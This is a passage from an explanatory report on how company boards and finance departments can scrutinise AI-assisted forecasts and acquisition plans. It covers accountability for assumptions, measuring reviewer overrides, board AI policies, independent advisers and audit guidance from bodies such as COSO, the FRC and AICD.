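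For the acquisition, the plan would have to name a person responsible for each assumption that could reverse the decision. A sensitivity table identifies these few assumptions, so the list needn't be long. The head of the business unit could answer for growth, the financial controller for next year's cash and the treasurer for the discount rate. Each would have to be able to explain their figure to the board without using the model.

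One of COSO's cases resembles that of the missing customer contract. A finance team's AI used outdated payment terms from an old customer contract, which distorted its cash forecasts. The team now requires every forecast to use payment terms from a checked collection of current contracts. This works for a company's contracts with its own customers, but before an acquisition the buyer sees only those of the target's contracts that the seller provides, so the named person would have to ask what is missing.

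A person named as responsible for a figure can become a scapegoat for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. COSO partly addresses this by pairing accountability with authority, so she should be able to demand more time or refuse to sign off on the figure. The older accountability research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite gives the proposal to name a responsible person more experimental support than most of the others have, though nobody in those studies was defending a company's forecast to its board.

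### Keeping people who can do the analysis

The FRC mentions that human knowledge and expertise may erode as auditors use AI, but does not discuss this further because its guidance covers only audit quality. A finance department could lose expertise quickly. An analyst who has only ever edited AI forecasts may not know which assumptions usually go wrong. COSO warns that "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure" and recommends continuous training.

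Practice at finding errors in AI-made plans would be closer to reviewers' work than training in prompting. A short introduction to prompting did not protect the BCG consultants from GPT-4's mistake, and a course on writing better prompts may leave a finance department more vulnerable to such mistakes. The company could test whether the error-finding practice works by planting errors in plans for reviewers to find.

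A company could also have its analysts prepare some forecasts without AI. Suppose a department produces 50 investment cases a year, and each takes 40 hours by hand and 10 with AI. AI then saves 1,500 hours a year. Doing five of the cases by hand as well as with AI would take another 200 hours, or about 13% of the saving. The company would keep people who can do the work, and it would learn how its analysts compare with the system on its own plans, which few benchmarks measure.

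The analysts should finish their version before they see the AI's. The FRC similarly suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view to compare with the output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested procedures that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, such as deciding before seeing it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these procedures than when the advice came with an explanation. But they liked the procedures less, so a busy department may well drop the practice after a few months.

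A company needs some analysts who know when to call the sales director, even if software is better than they are at discounting cash flows. This is a reason to preserve their skills even where AI outperforms people, as it did in the teacher-recruitment experiment, and the expense can seem unnecessary.

### Is it a review or a signature?

COSO lists the percentage of decisions with reviewer sign-off among its illustrative measures for AI forecasts, but a company could score 100% even if its reviewers signed without reading. In a 2013 practice alert, PCAOB staff warned US auditors that a signature alone is little or no evidence that a review works. Auditors have to find out what the reviewer compared, how large a difference led her to investigate, and how she resolved it; a board can ask the same questions about a plan.

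The rate at which reviewers change or reject AI output tells a board more. COSO proposes several versions of this measure, including how often staff override automated entries and how many AI summaries need correction. A rate near zero is a warning sign, as in the case of the cancelled grants, but a high rate is ambiguous. Suppose reviewers at three companies each change 100 of the 1,000 assumptions that an AI system proposed:

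| System and reviewer | Wrong assumptions | Wrong ones changed | Sound ones changed | Wrong ones left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system, half-attentive reviewer | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Better system, careful reviewer | 110 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Good system, reviewer who wants to look busy | 20 | 10 | 90 | 10, plus any she made worse |

All three companies report a correction rate of 10%. To tell them apart, someone other than the reviewer has to recheck a sample that includes assumptions the reviewer left unchanged. In a random sample of 50 unchanged assumptions, that person would expect to find five or six wrong ones at the first company and probably one or none at the second. The third company's problem would appear only in a sample of the reviewer's changes.

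The direction of the changes also matters. If a reviewer is equally likely to raise or lower each valuation, at least nine out of ten changes will be increases only about 1% of the time. Such a pattern gives a board reason to suspect that management is steering the result. There may be an innocent explanation, since a model whose valuations are usually too low would need mostly upward corrections. But the share forecasts described earlier tended to be too optimistic, so a board might expect more cuts than increases.

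Written reasons make overrides easier to judge. COSO recommends attaching the reason to each overridden entry and recording when reviewers disagree about a forecast. A director can check a reason like "Reduced to 2% because the largest contract expires in year two" more easily than "Adjusted for prudence", which refers to nothing specific. A language model can produce phrases like the second for every line.

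Time records can rule out a real review but can't confirm one. If a reviewer signs a plan with 40 assumptions 12 minutes after opening the file, she had 18 seconds for each on average. If she signs after an hour and a half, she had enough time for a closer look but may have spent it on other work. Speed targets also encourage hasty reviews. COSO suggests tracking how long exceptions wait for review in automated bookkeeping, which is sensible for invoices, but using the same measure for investment cases would reward whoever signs fastest.

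A reviewer also needs the authority to reject a plan. A board can check this by asking when someone last stopped one and what happened to that person afterwards. COSO says that reviewers of forecasts should be competent and independent, and that different people should configure the AI and approve its output. If a finance chief's bonus depends on completing an acquisition, her independence in reviewing it is doubtful, however carefully she reads.

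COSO also recommends comparing forecasts with results, which requires a suitable measure. One measure it suggests is the mean absolute percentage error, the average percentage gap between forecast and result. A finance department could report excellent accuracy on this measure even for an acquisition that should not have gone ahead. If the acquisition plan forecasts 3% annual growth and the target grows by 2%, annual cash flow forecasts are wrong by an average of only 2% over the first five years. But the valuation is 20% too high, because it extends the growth error indefinitely.

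### Board policies and approved tools

Law firms mostly recommend that boards adopt a written policy on AI. Goodwin recommends a policy that limits board work to tools the company controls, bans personal accounts, defines which confidential material directors may enter into AI tools, and requires human review before AI-generated text goes into the company's records. Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) suggests putting a short principle in the company's public governance guidelines and the details in a separate policy that directors review each year. The firm also advises checking that any public statement matches actual practice.

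Many boards still have no AI policy. Adopting one would not by itself improve scrutiny, and may only add paperwork, because most of the recommended clauses protect information. A board could follow every rule on passwords, privilege and deletion without anyone questioning a growth rate in the board materials. Rules on verifying AI output matter more for scrutiny, but they tend to be the vaguest. Goodwin says directors should test the output and weigh it as one input among several, but does not specify how.

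Even so, a policy that provides a secure tool has a practical advantage over no policy. The AICD's *Using AI on board papers* reports that Australian directors already use products such as Claude and Microsoft Copilot on board packs, often before any formal policy exists. When some directors do this privately, the others don't know which questions came from an AI or what confidential material those directors have shared with it.

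Banning directors from using AI would probably make their use of it harder to see. It could also leave directors who obey the ban less informed than managers, who have the tools. AICD found that some organisations prohibited external AI altogether, and it lists restrictive policies and directors' lack of access to company systems as barriers to adoption. A temporary ban on uploading board papers is still reasonable if the papers are sensitive and the board has no secure system. Such a ban can still let directors use AI to research competitors and markets from public sources.

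Policies also have to specify who can see the questions directors put to AI tools. A PwC memorandum on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance recommends that lawyers consider whether management should review directors' prompts. AICD describes a feedback loop in which directors' questions to their own AI feed into the system that management uses to write papers, and expects the papers to improve as a result. They may well improve, but a chief executive who knows the evening before a meeting that a director has been asking about customer contracts can also prepare a smooth answer.

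Goodwin recommends keeping material for the independent directors' private sessions away from management, and a board could extend this to all directors' AI prompts. The chair or an outside lawyer may be a safer choice to look after the prompts than the general counsel, who usually reports to the chief executive. At Star, the general counsel was one of the two executives who kept information from the board.

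The PwC memorandum also proposes that directors whose AI tools contradict management take the discrepancy to a designated management contact, ideally before the meeting, and that the company set rules for when it goes to the chair. Going to the contact first would save time on simple misunderstandings. For example, if a director's tool finds average sales growth of 2% where the plan shows 3%, the contact may quickly establish that the two figures cover different years. However, the contact might settle the matter with one director without the others hearing of it. A line in the board pack recording the discrepancy and its explanation would inform them.

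### Shorter papers and longer discussions

The AICD treats it as a warning sign when directors use AI to find fundamental information that management should have provided. The remedy is for management to write shorter papers that put the material risks first, which Justice Lee also wanted.

A shorter paper gives management more control over what directors see, and omissions as well as length caused problems for Star's directors. A board can limit that control by specifying what the first page must contain. For the acquisition, it could require the assumptions that would reverse the decision if changed, the worst plausible outcome, and the name and argument of anyone in the company who disagreed. The appendices would remain available. If employees dare to disagree in writing, the company could supply the last item by following COSO's recommendation to record disagreement among reviewers.

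Directors also need time to ask questions. If ten directors have 40 minutes for the purchase, each has four minutes, including management's answers. A board could discuss a large acquisition at two meetings, leaving time in between to find answers. But sellers impose deadlines, and a board that meets four to six times a year can't always wait for its next meeting. Discussing the acquisition before management has a finished plan and a price avoids some of this pressure. It also involves directors at the stage when, according to Ferreira and Li, a chief executive with AI has less reason to consult them.

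The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) advises boards to let directors speak before anyone consults an AI model, so that its first answer doesn't anchor the discussion. At a strategy day, the board of the Australian organisation Women for Election used a model to challenge its assumptions live. According to AICD, the model helped identify overlooked patterns, but its answers disrupted the conversation unless the facilitator planned pauses for them.

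Many documents also say that people must take the final decision. Australian law already requires this, since only a natural person can be a director. The rule is worth stating where a company lets AI agents carry out transactions, but a board can satisfy it without considering the decision, by approving whatever the system recommends.

### Independent advice for directors

Directors who doubt the forecast can hire someone to examine it, and the OECD principles support doing this at the company's expense. Whether the cost is justified depends mainly on the size of the decision. Suppose an independent analyst charges 300,000. A company that pays 1,800m for a business worth 1,667m loses 133m, so the fee is worthwhile if the analyst prevents one such mistake in about 440 deals. For a 20m investment overpriced in the same proportion, the analyst would have to prevent one in five. Boards could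 therefore always seek a second opinion on decisions above a set size.

The adviser should receive the same fee whether or not the purchase goes ahead, because an adviser paid on completion has an interest in favouring the purchase. The adviser may also use AI, so the board should ask it for the same statement about its use of AI that management must give.

An AI tool reserved for the board is a cheaper form of independent analysis. In a hypothetical case from AICD, directors considering an acquisition in Asia query a system that holds the company's old board papers and minutes. They learn that the board considered a similar purchase before any of them joined, and they ask management for a supplementary paper. For the 1,800m purchase, such a tool could retrieve the forecasts from previous acquisitions, which directors need to judge whether management is habitually optimistic, but its records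 would include only what management had told earlier boards.

AICD and the PwC memorandum both warn that directors who do their own analysis may start doing management's job. The concern is reasonable, because a director who builds her own forecast and argues for 2.2% may find it hard to judge the result impartially two years later. In AICD's example, the directors stay within their role because they use their findings to ask for a better paper. Directors can also test management's assumptions without proposing replacements. Boards that do no analysis avoid the problem, but they can only accept or reject what they receive.

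### Auditors and outside assurance

The FRC sorts the risks of an audit firm's AI tool into three groups. The output may be deficient, people may misuse a sound output, or the firm's methodology may allow a procedure that doesn't meet auditing standards. In its example of misuse, a tool finds and summarises any leases in a set of contracts, but an auditor mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contracts and so never looks for other obligations. A director could make the same mistake with an AI summary that covers only the financial terms of an acquisition.

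Under the FRC's guidance, testing and human review can partly substitute for each other. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. If staff write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to what the tool will do, and the review may need to be more thorough. Binding standards already require audit firms to run a system of quality management, but the FRC lets firms judge how to balance testing and review.

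In one of its examples, the hypothetical firm uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes. The firm considers a more complex system that might be reliable enough for auditors to skip the originals, but doubts that current models can achieve this consistently. Its auditors therefore still read the minutes, and use the summary to decide where to look more closely. This is stricter than many directors' current practice with their own papers. Reading the full text also gives up much of the time saving, which a company might not accept for routine reports.

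Both the FRC and COSO suggest using one AI model to check another. Different models share many errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than the guidance implies. The same caution applies when an auditor uses AI to examine an estimate that the client produced with AI.

A board could commission outside assurance for a plan that never reaches the accounts. Under ISAE 3400, an international standard for such work, the accountant can state an opinion that the forecast follows properly from its assumptions. On the assumptions themselves, the accountant normally reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest they are unreasonable. The board would therefore get much weaker assurance on the assumption of 3% growth than on the discounting formula.

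American law also bars a company's auditor from providing it with valuations or opinions on whether a price is fair, so a board that wants those has to hire another firm. That firm will work largely from documents that management and the seller provide. The board should ask it to speak to the sales director too and, if the seller allows it, to the target's largest customers, because it might otherwise miss the contract that expires in the second year.
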